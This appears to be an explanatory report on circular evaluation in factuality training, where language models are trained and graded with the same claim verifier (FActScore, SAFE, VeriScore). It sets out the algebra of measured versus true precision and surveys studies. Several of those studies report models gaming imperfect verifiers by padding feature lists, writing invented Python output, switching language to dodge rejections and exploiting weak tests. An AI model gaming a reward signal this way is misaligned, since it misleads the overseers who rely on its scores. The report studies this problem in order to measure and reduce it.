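# When the verifier that trains a language model for factuality also grades it

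## What does it mean to train and grade a model with the same claim verifier?

Large language models write text by predicting one word after another. They write fluently about people, illnesses or historical events but mix invented details with correct ones, an error researchers call hallucination. Factuality training methods aim to reduce these false statements. Since 2023, several research groups have trained models against an automatic claim verifier, a program that splits an answer into separate claims, looks up evidence for each one and labels it supported or not supported. The model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, learns to write answers that earn better labels.

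Researchers also use claim verifiers to measure how factual a finished model is. They can train a policy with a verifier and then report, as their main result, that the policy scores higher under the same verifier. The policy may have become more truthful, but it may also have partly learned to make claims that the verifier accepts whether or not they are true. The score alone cannot distinguish between these two effects.

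### From an answer to a score

Most claim verifiers follow the three stages that Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, set out: claim extraction, evidence retrieval and claim verification. A last step turns the labels into a number. Suppose someone asks a policy for a biography of Halla Brenning, an invented botanist, and it writes:

> Halla Brenning was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1902. She catalogued the mosses of Svalbard, the dullest job in Arctic science, and won the Varden Medal in 1951.

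In the extraction stage, a language model rewrites this text as a list of short statements that make sense on their own, so "she" becomes "Halla Brenning". The remark about the dullest job is an opinion, which some verifiers would extract and others would not, so we set it aside for now. For each remaining claim, the verifier fetches passages from Wikipedia or a web search. A language model then compares the claim with the passages and gives a verdict.

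| Claim | In fact | Verdict | What the verifier found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brenning was Norwegian | true | supported | several pages agree |
| Brenning was a botanist | true | supported | several pages agree |
| Brenning was born in Bergen | false | supported | a page about her student years in Bergen |
| Brenning was born in 1902 | false | not supported | pages give 1904 |
| Brenning catalogued the mosses of Svalbard | true | supported | a museum page |
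| Brenning won the Varden Medal in 1951 | true | not supported | nothing; the only record is a printed yearbook |

Two of the six verdicts are wrong. The verifier accepted a false birthplace because a retrieved page mentioned Brenning and Bergen close together, and it rejected a true claim about a medal because it lacked evidence. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim without retrieved support gets the same "not supported" label as a false one. A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of false claims it labels supported, here one in two.

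Factual precision is *P* = *S*/*T*, where *T* is the number of extracted claims and *S* is the number labeled "supported". For this biography, *P* is 4/6, or 67%. The true figure is also 67%, because four of the six claims are true, but they are not the same four that the verifier labeled "supported".

A policy that wrote only "Halla Brenning was a botanist" would score 100% on precision. Papers therefore often report *S*, the count of supported claims, as a measure of detail. Others use F1@*K*, where *K* is a chosen number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Recall is *S*/*K*, capped at 1, and F1@*K* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With *K* = 8, the Brenning biography has a recall of 0.50 and an F1@8 of 0.57. All these scores weight every claim equally, so a claim about her nationality counts as much as one about her life's work.

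### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three verifiers recur in the literature. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built one of them, *FActScore*, around biographies. It breaks an answer into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. A model's score is its average factual precision over the prompts it answers, so it excludes refusals and does not take into account how many facts an answer contains. Min and colleagues first obtained these scores from human annotators, then built an automatic estimator, which papers on factuality training mostly rely on. FActScore deliberately defines correctness relative to a chosen knowledge source, so an atomic fact counts as correct when that source supports it.

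Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It extends FActScore's approach beyond biographies by replacing Wikipedia with Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) says that SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, then adds a step that resolves vague references and another that decides whether a claim is worth checking. SAFE reports F1@*K*, and according to *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on a later benchmark, the recall part is based on the answer length that people prefer.

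Song and colleagues designed VeriScore for answers that mix facts with other material. It extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state that outside sources could confirm. It skips opinions, advice and fiction, so it would drop the remark about the dullest job before the verdict stage. VeriScore also keeps an event's modifiers together, so it would probably treat the place and year of Brenning's birth as one claim, which fails if either part is unsupported. It uses each claim as a Google query and retrieves up to ten results. A claim counts as unsupported if the results contradict it or if they neither support nor contradict it. VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims across the answers of all the models being compared.

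### How verdicts become a training signal

In online reinforcement learning the verifier runs inside the training loop. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, do this with VeriScore, in a method that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. For each prompt the policy writes four answers, and each answer earns a reward:

reward = *S*/(*T* + 1) + λ · log(1 + *S*) + μ · *J*

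The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The logarithm rewards detail. *J* is 1 if a separate judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, and is meant to keep the policy on topic. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. In their main model, Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, so most of the reward comes from VeriScore's verdicts.

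The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group. If four biographies of Brenning have 4 of 6, 5 of 6, 3 of 8 and 6 of 12 claims supported, their rewards, leaving *J* aside, are 0.57, 0.71, 0.33 and 0.46, with a mean of 0.52. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and adjusts the policy's weights to make the two biographies above the mean more likely and the two below it less likely. The truth about Brenning affects this calculation only through the verifier's labels. If the biography quoted above is the one with 4 of 6, rejecting its false birthplace would have lowered its reward to 0.43 and the group mean to 0.48, and the update would have made that biography less likely.

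Offline training collects the verdicts beforehand. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten short biographies for each person in their training set, scored them with FActScore and compared every biography with every other, which gives 45 pairs per person. In each pair the one with the higher factual precision became the preferred answer; ties dropped out. The policy then learned from the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, let *d*(*y*) be the logarithm of the policy's probability of writing *y*, minus the same logarithm for a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO minimises

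−log σ(β · [*d*(preferred) − *d*(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the policy stays to the frozen copy. Minimising this quantity raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The size of the gap in precision plays no part in the formula, only its direction, which is one reason to choose the pairs with care. When Chen and colleagues built a DPO baseline they kept a single pair per prompt, the one with the widest gap, and only if the gap exceeded 0.1 and the two answers had nearly the same length.

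An online verifier keeps scoring new phrasing as the policy produces it, while an offline verifier finishes scoring before DPO begins. In an intermediate design, *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels single answers as desirable or undesirable by their SAFE score and periodically draws fresh answers from the policy as it changes. Verdicts can also be used before any reinforcement learning, as when Chen and colleagues use VeriScore to pick the best of ten answers for the policy to imitate. In all of these designs, the policy moves towards what one particular verifier, the training verifier, accepts.

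### Circular evaluation

The evaluation verifier gives the verdicts that produce the score in the results table. An evaluation is circular when this verifier is also the training verifier or shares its errors. Two verifiers can share errors to varying degrees, since they may have a search engine, a prompt or an underlying language model in common. A held-out verifier, by contrast, had no part in training, tuning, or choosing which saved version of the policy to publish.

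Researchers in other fields have described the same problem. In machine translation, *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it metric interference and expresses it in compact notation. Ordinarily, a metric *M* scores the output of a model with weights θ. If *M* influenced those weights, they become θ(*M*), and *M* is scoring output that already depends on *M*. In search, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem circularity and gives an extreme example using BM25, a classic formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If the relevant documents were defined as BM25's own top ten, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would accept the test.

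*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic evaluation of written reports, uses "circular judgments" in a related sense, for cases where the language model that wrote a text also scores it. In this report, an evaluation is circular if the verifier that grades the policy also supplied its training rewards, even when the two are built on different companies' models.

Circular evaluation is a separate problem from testing on the training prompts, which lets a model repeat what it has memorised. Tian and colleagues avoided the second problem by training on biographies of 296 people and testing on biographies of 59 others. Their evaluation was still circular, because FActScore supplied both the training preferences and the main test scores. New prompts don't remove the circularity, because a habit that raises the verifier's score carries over from one person's biography to the next. Conversely,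 if human fact-checkers graded biographies of people from the training set, the test would have leaked prompts but would not be circular.

A verifier can also be wrong by the same amount for every model, and this is a much milder defect. Let *b* be the verifier's error, its measured precision minus the true precision. Then

measured gain = true gain + (*b* after training − *b* before training)

A verifier that scores both models ten points too low still measures the gain correctly, because the errors cancel. Min and colleagues relied on a similar cancellation. Their best estimators made mistakes on individual facts, yet ranked three commercial systems in the same order as human annotators. Nobody had trained those systems against FActScore, which did not exist when they came out. Training against a verifier tends to change *b*, because the policy drifts towards claims that the verifier wrongly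 accepts. The bracketed term in the equation is the inflation, which is the part of a gain under the training verifier that an independent measurement of the same models does not confirm.

### Why authors reuse the verifier

The plainest reason is cost. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human checking. The online training run of Chen and colleagues covers roughly 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so human labels at that price would cost about $64,000, and training would have to pause for them before every update. Chen and colleagues cite the same $4 figure to explain why their study has no human validation.

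Automatic verification is cheaper but still takes considerable computing. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore makes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls for an average answer, and takes about 100 seconds. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild it to run in parallel, using 32 high-end graphics processors, before it could score an answer in under five seconds. A team that has set up such a system can grade its test answers at little extra cost.

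Researchers also reuse established verifiers so that they can compare new methods with older ones, whose papers report FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its primary metric, now with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Chen and colleagues trained with their fast version of VeriScore and graded with the original, which runs on different language models. They did this partly for consistency with earlier work and partly as evidence against overfitting to one judge, but they still list as a limitation the risk that the policy has adapted to quirks of the VeriScore procedure. Even with a shared metric, results can be hard to compare. Amatya and colleagues examined five factuality training methods and found no base model or evaluation dataset common to all five papers.

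The most basic reason is that long answers, unlike answers to short questions, have no answer key. SimpleQA, a benchmark introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), pairs each question with a reference answer. A language model compares each response with that answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the benchmark's creators read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with the grader on two. A training reward can use the same kind of key. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues examined, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one and +1 for declining to answer.

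Training and grading with the same answer key is a smaller worry, because people fixed the key before the policy wrote anything. If the key gives 1904 as the year of Brenning's birth, a policy that answers 1902 fails however it words the reply. Graders can still make mistakes when matching replies to the key. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version of the benchmark, lists hedged replies and approximate numbers among the cases where graders disagree. But nobody can list in advance every true statement that a good biography of Brenning might contain, so the verifier has to gather new evidence for each claim. Because VeriScore uses the claim as the search query, the policy's wording affects which pages the search returns.

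## Why can the verifier's score rise faster than the truth?

Training changes what the policy writes, which can change how often a claim verifier rejects true claims and accepts false ones. Some algebra shows when this inflates the verifier's score relative to the truth and when it does the opposite.

### Measured and true precision

Let *p* be a policy's true precision, the share of its claims that are true. Let *s* be the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate. True claims add *p*·*s* to the accepted share and false claims add (1 − *p*)·*f*, so the measured precision is

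*m* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

In the Brenning biography, four of the six claims were true. The verifier accepted three of those four and one of the two false ones, so *m* = (4/6)(3/4) + (2/6)(1/2) = 4/6, which is the 67% it reported.

Epidemiologists have long used this relationship for medical tests that miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and points out that the raw score is too high when true accuracy is low and too low when true accuracy is high. The raw score equals the true accuracy at *p* = *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*). A verifier with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20 therefore overstates a policy's precision when the true value is below 67% and understates it when the true value is above 67%.

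### Splitting a gain into its parts

Write 0 for the policy before training, 1 for the policy after it, and Δ for the change between them. Subtracting one measured precision from the other gives

*m*₁ − *m*₀ = (*s*₀ − *f*₀)·Δ*p* + *p*₁·Δ*s* + (1 − *p*₁)·Δ*f*

The term with Δ*p* is how much the verifier's score would rise if its error rates stayed the same. The term with Δ*s* comes from the verifier accepting a larger share of the true claims, and the term with Δ*f* comes from it accepting a larger share of the false ones.

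Suppose training raises true precision from 0.50 to 0.60. The table compares a verifier whose error rates stay fixed with one whose error rates change.

| | Before training | After, same error rates | After, changed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True precision, *p* | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| True claims accepted, *s* | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False claims accepted, *f* | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Measured precision, *m* | 0.550 | 0.620 | 0.712 |
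| Measured gain | | 7.0 points | 16.2 points |

With fixed error rates, the verifier reports a gain of 7 points when the true gain is 10. Such a verifier never overstates a gain, because the factor *s* − *f* can't exceed 1. As long as it accepts true claims more often than false ones, its score also rises and falls with the share of claims that are true.

When the error rates change, the 16.2-point gain consists of 7.0 points from the rise in true precision, 0.6 × 0.02 = 1.2 from the rise in *s*, and 0.4 × 0.20 = 8.0 from the rise in *f*. The inflation is 6.2 points. If true precision had stayed at 0.50 and only *f* had risen to 0.40, the verifier's score would still have risen by 10 points. If true precision had fallen to 0.45 with the same rise in *f*, the score would have risen by 7.5 points.

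A rise in *s* can be harmful when it comes from leaving out true claims. If the policy drops the claim about Brenning's medal, which is true but was rejected by the verifier, the biography has five claims left and the verifier accepts four of them. Measured precision rises from 67% to 80%, while true precision falls from 67% to 60%.

### Why agreement with humans before training is not enough

A verifier can therefore overstate a gain only if its error rates differ between the two policies. Both *s* and *f* describe a verifier applied to one policy's claims, so figures from a validation study of one policy need not hold for another. In the worked example, the verifier correctly judges 85% of the original policy's claims and 79% of the trained policy's. The second figure still looks respectable, but the verifier accepts twice as large a share of the trained policy's false claims.

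Correcting the score doesn't help if the correction uses old error rates. Solving the first equation for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, with *s* and *f* estimated from a human-labeled sample. It removes the bias when these rates are right. But applying it to the trained policy's score of 0.712 with the original rates (0.90 and 0.20) gives 0.731, which is further from the true value of 0.60 than the uncorrected score.

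*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same thing with real models. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the two judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. For Mistral Large, *s* − *f* was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Fiedler trained neither model against the judges, so a judge's error rates can evidently differ a good deal between models even without such training.

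### Random errors and persistent errors

The verifier stays fixed during training, but *f* can still rise if the verifier's errors are systematic rather than random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, so both error rates stay constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on the question and the content of the answer, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

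A verifier might accept every false claim with a 20% chance, independently each time and whatever the claim is about. Some biographies will then score higher by chance, and GRPO will make those biographies more likely. But when the policy repeats a false claim, the chance of acceptance is again 20%. No kind of false claim gets more reward on average than any other, so the policy can't learn which kinds to favor, and *f* stays at 0.20 on its fresh answers.

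Random errors weaken the training signal, though by less than one might expect. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. For each group of answers, they reversed every test result with probability *q*. This reverses the group's update, so the average update is (1 − 2*q*) times the correct one. At *q* = 0.20, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its original strength. When evaluated with error-free tests, the trained models scored within 1 point of the noise-free baseline at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, of up to about 4 points even at the lowest noise rate. The noise was redrawn each time a task came up, and Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

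A persistent error is one that the verifier makes repeatedly on the same type of claim. Suppose the policy makes two types of false claims. Some give wrong dates, and the verifier accepts 10% of them. Others name a place the person had some connection with, as Brenning had with Bergen, and the verifier accepts 60% of those because search results mention the person and the place together.

If 80% of the false claims are about dates and 20% are about places, then *f* = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. During training, false claims about places earn more reward than false claims about dates, so the share about places grows. Once it reaches 60%, *f* = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.40. So *f* doubles, as in the worked example, even though the verifier's rates for dates and places have not changed.

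Held-out prompts can't replace a held-out verifier, because the training verifier will still accept 60% of the false claims about places in biographies of new people. In the worked example, a held-out verifier that accepted 90% of true claims and only 10% of each type of false claim would measure a gain of 8 points instead of 16.2.

Egashira and colleagues saw false acceptance rates rise in this way when they trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract long decimals. The right answers are easy to compute, so the researchers could add chosen errors to a perfect checker and still count how many answers were actually correct. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed final performance. When the checker also accepted near misses, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of 500. Almost every answer then earned full reward, and learning stalled.

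They also tried a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", performance levelled off early. Performance collapsed to almost nothing when the word was "python", because the models began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer started with a lower false acceptance rate than one that accepted them on both sides, but training against it went worse. The one-sided checker steadily pushed the models towards guessing too high or too low. The errors were planted and the task was simple, so the experiment shows what persistent errors can do, but not how common such errors are in real verifiers.

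### Proxy and gold scores

To measure inflation, researchers need a second score that stands in for the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for such experiments. It studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

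They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. They used reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fit the gold score *R*, measured relative to the starting policy:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β·*d*)

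reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β·log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constants α and β take different values for each method, and this β is unrelated to the β in DPO.

In the best-of-*n* formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score improves. The proxy score rises faster, which Gao and colleagues attribute to noise. They argue that some of the optimisation goes into picking answers that the proxy happened to score too high. In a simple model where the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, the true score rises half as much as the proxy score. Because the true score still rises, this sort of noise can explain a gap between the two scores but not a fall in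 the gold score.

The fall comes from β, whose effect grows as the policy moves further. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its predictions stop tracking the gold score. For instance, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell.

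Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula on data up to *n* = 1,000 and successfully tested it up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope. Both formulas describe learned preference models. A claim verifier retrieves evidence for each claim, so its scores may not follow the same curves. The gold model was also a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might make the synthetic results differ from real ones.

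Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and mislabeled 25% of the proxy's training pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The gold score again rose at first and then fell. Training five proxies and using the lowest of their scores prevented the fall under best-of-*n*. Under reinforcement learning, preventing the fall also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Averaging the five scores was less reliable because one proxy's overestimate still raises the average.

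### A test with an exact answer

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, replaced the gold model with an exact calculation. Their task uses "gates", lists of rules that allow or block an action by an AI agent. Each gate takes ten features as input, such as the tool, the target domain and the agent's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which ones each decision depended on. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, must explain a decision by naming the features responsible. The explanation's true score combines precision (the share of named features that mattered) with recall (the share of needed features that were named), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

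The researchers trained copies of this policy for 150 steps against verifiers they had degraded in seven ways, and also computed the true score during training. One degraded verifier checked only whether the named features were sufficient to settle the decision. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the policy could pass this check by naming nearly every feature.

The policy began with a true score of 0.731 on 96 test cases from gates outside the training set. After training, the degraded verifier gave the policy 0.940 on those cases, but the policy's true score had fallen to 0.667. One explanation from late in training named eight features when only three determined the decision. A verifier that measured recall and ignored precision also led the policy to name too many features, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. Training on the exact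 score instead raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

Since these test cases came from new gates, new prompts alone would not have exposed the problem. The habit also persisted on real access rules with features the policy had never seen. The policy named almost every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965, but only 70% of the features it named were relevant. A factuality reward that counted supported claims without penalizing unsupported ones would encourage similar padding.

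Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on prepared explanations of known quality. They recorded how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tended to score too high or too low. The sufficiency verifier misranked 21% of pairs. In the main set of runs, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage, for the same amount of misranking, as verifiers that scored too low. One degraded verifier, which used a language model to read the explanations, misranked few of them. The policy trained against it reached 0.865, about the same as with training on the exact score, though this was a single run.

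The size of the damage is uncertain. In all ten runs on a second implementation, the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score relative to exact training, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They trained no model above 4 billion parameters. Also, claims in ordinary prose have no finite list of possibilities from which to compute the truth.

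### Natural errors in code tests

The errors in that study were planted, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all three. These errors are persistent because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

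Zhang registered the main hypotheses in advance and trained two sets of models on the same 250 tasks, with the same settings and five random seeds each. Zhang used the original tests to reward one set and the extra tests to reward the other. The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 400 steps. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets on tasks held out from training.

The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward, but the held-out scores differed by only 0.20 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. The weak tests made training look more successful than it was, but did not do much measurable harm to the model.

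Training did not teach the models to exploit gaps in the original tests. Programs that passed those tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The models had produced such programs before training began. Zhang could predict which tasks would reward them by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other model families showed no increase in the share of these programs, although the evidence for one family was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

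This mostly inflates the score's level and only slightly inflates its gain. If 15% of accepted programs are wrong throughout training, and the tests reject no correct ones, the accepted share is always about 1.18 times the correct share, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 11.8. Even these figures may overstate the problem, because the extra tests make mistakes too. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 48% were wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%.

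Zhang's result seems to conflict with the padding experiment, but the two involve different kinds of verifier error. Each gap in the MBPP tests belongs to one task, so a wrong program that passes one task's tests doesn't help on the next. Even within the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another. In the padding experiment, naming every feature works on every gate. A claim verifier that accepts a place whenever a search result mentions it near a person's name probably has this more general kind of error, because the same habit would raise a model's score across thousands of biographies. Scale may matter too, because Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs.

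Zhang advises measuring progress on tasks the model has not trained on, but the experiment changed the tests as well as the tasks. Of the 128 held-out MBPP tasks, 47 had weak original tests, so scoring with those tests would have accepted wrong programs there too.

### When the verifier hides real gains

A verifier's score can also understate a true gain. If the verifier accepts only 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a true gain of 10 points appears as 5.5, because *s* − *f* is 0.55. The shortfall grows if training leads the policy to state true but obscure facts for which a search finds no evidence. In the earlier example, if *s* fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and *f* stayed the same, the reported gain would be only 1 point, even though true precision had risen by 10.

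Current claim verifiers may be wrong more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. Two annotators checked VeriScore's verdicts for Amatya and colleagues. On the claims where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. An unchanged VeriScore is therefore weak evidence that a policy has not improved.

One of the degraded verifiers that Arunkumar and colleagues tested hid the policy's improvement. It used an outdated gate with a rule missing, much as a claim verifier might use an old copy of Wikipedia. In two runs, its final training scores were 0.619 and 0.458, although the policy's true scores on held-out gates had risen from 0.731 to 0.875 and 0.840. Training still worked because GRPO-style updates depend on how answers compare within a group, and the outdated verifier usually ranked good explanations above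 bad ones even though it scored the good ones too low.

Random errors also produced low verifier scores, but they lowered the true score as well. Each explanation involves ten features, so a verifier that misread each feature with a probability of 15% made at least one error in about 80% of explanations. In one run, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.678, and the verifier's score was 0.515. This setting is much harsher than the one Plesner and colleagues tested, where a 15% error rate left most groups of answers untouched.

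Policies can also learn to avoid false rejections. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen then began to answer in Chinese, while OLMo began to repeat certain English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. These changes in language raised the models' reward early on, without a matching improvement in arithmetic. Both models did eventually learn the arithmetic, but later than they would have with an accurate checker.

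## What did human annotators find when they rechecked verifier-trained models?

People can test whether a verifier's error rates changed during training by fact-checking answers that the same model wrote before and after training. Few research groups have published such a check. The two fullest comparisons date from 2023 and cover Llama-1-7B and T5, both now outdated. More recent studies provide less evidence. Chen and colleagues ran no human check, and Amatya and colleagues found 84% agreement between VeriScore and annotators on 300 claims, but pooled claims from untrained and trained models.

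In both 2023 comparisons, human annotators confirmed that training had made the models considerably more accurate. The same figures suggest that the verifiers had become worse at catching the remaining errors.

### Biographies and medical answers

Tian and colleagues trained Llama-1-7B on FActScore preferences for biographies and for questions about medical conditions. They hired annotators through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, at an estimated $16 to $18 an hour. Each annotator received the prompt, the model's response and the title of a Wikipedia article to check it against. The annotators counted the facts in the response themselves, without using FActScore's list of claims, and then counted how many were incorrect.

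| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, annotators | 58.2% | 84.6% | +26.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | +25.2 |
| Medical answers, annotators | 66.2% | 83.8% | +17.6 |
| Medical answers, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | +27.2 |

On biographies, the annotators found a slightly larger gain than FActScore showed, so FActScore did not inflate the gain. On medical answers, the FActScore gain was 9.6 points larger than the one the annotators found, so more than a third of the FActScore gain is unconfirmed.

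FActScore's errors changed despite the close match on biographies. After the model was trained, FActScore accepted 92.1% of its claims, but the annotators found only 84.6% to be true. Even if FActScore accepted every true claim, the other 7.5 percentage points must be false claims. Since 15.4% of all claims were false, FActScore accepted at least 49% of the false ones. The same calculation for the untrained model gives at least 21%. The real rates depend on how many true claims FActScore rejected. If it accepted 95% of true claims both times, its false acceptance rate rose from 28% to 76%. The rate could have stayed at 49% only if FActScore accepted 80% of true claims before training and all of them afterward.

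The gains still match because the trained model makes few false claims, so its score rises little when FActScore accepts a larger share of them. But training removed 63% of errors by the annotators' count and 76% by FActScore's.

A sample biography in the paper's appendix contains an error that remained after training. The trained model wrote that Greta Gerwig received an Oscar nomination for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*, but her nominations for that film were for directing and writing. A passage about her, the film and the Oscars would contain nearly every word of the false claim, though the paper does not report whether FActScore marked the claim as supported.

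### Why the medical answers differ

On medical answers, FActScore's score was 12.8 points below the annotators' figure before training and 3.2 points below it afterwards. It was too strict both times, but its score rose 9.6 points more than the annotators' figure did, and this difference accounts for all the inflation.

A rise in false acceptance is an unlikely cause. If FActScore had accepted the same share of true claims before and after, its false acceptance rate would have had to rise from under 8% to at least 80%. It is more plausible that FActScore rejected a smaller share of true claims afterward. For example, if its false acceptance rate was 20% both times, the share of true claims it accepted would have risen from 70% to 92%.

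The instructions may explain why. The annotators counted incorrect facts, not unsupported ones. FActScore would penalize a true remark about stroke that is missing from the article on stroke, but an annotator might not count it as an error. Training against FActScore teaches a model to keep to what the article contains. FActScore's strictness probably matters less for biographies, where most of the relevant facts appear in the person's article.

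Style may also contribute, since plain sentences are probably easier to match to an encyclopedia. Tian and colleagues noticed that the trained models wrote simpler, more direct sentences, and GPT-4 rated the trained Llama-1 model as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions.

Chance could also account for much of the difference between the two domains. The researchers first published the figures without a sample size and later gave it as 25 responses per model. They don't report confidence intervals, inter-annotator agreement or the number of annotators per response. If the difference between FActScore and the annotators on a single response has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin on each inflation figure is about ±11 points, even with 25 responses per model in each domain. The true inflation could be zero on medical answers, or close to 10 points on biographies. The gains of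 26 and 18 points that annotators measured are larger than a margin of that size.

The medical sample also looks unusual. FActScore rose by 27.2 points on the responses that the annotators checked, but by only 7.7 points, from 63.0% to 70.7%, on the full medical test set. If the 17.6-point gain that the annotators found held for the full set, there would be no inflation. The researchers later reported new main results on larger test sets but left the human figures unchanged.

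### The GPT-4 error counts

Tian and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count the factual errors in each response. In each domain, they plotted GPT-4's average count against FActScore's for three models: the untrained one, one trained on FActScore preferences, and one trained on preferences derived from a model's own confidence. The two counts were highly correlated.

This is weaker evidence than the human check. The plot shows GPT-4's error counts only as fractions of the highest count in each domain, and the paper gives neither the raw counts nor a correlation coefficient. FActScore could also exaggerate the improvement even if the correlation is high. If GPT-4 counted 10, 8 and 6 errors where FActScore counted 10, 6 and 2, the correlation would be perfect, but the improvement measured by FActScore would be twice as large. The plot does make it unlikely that FActScore ranked the models in the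 wrong order.

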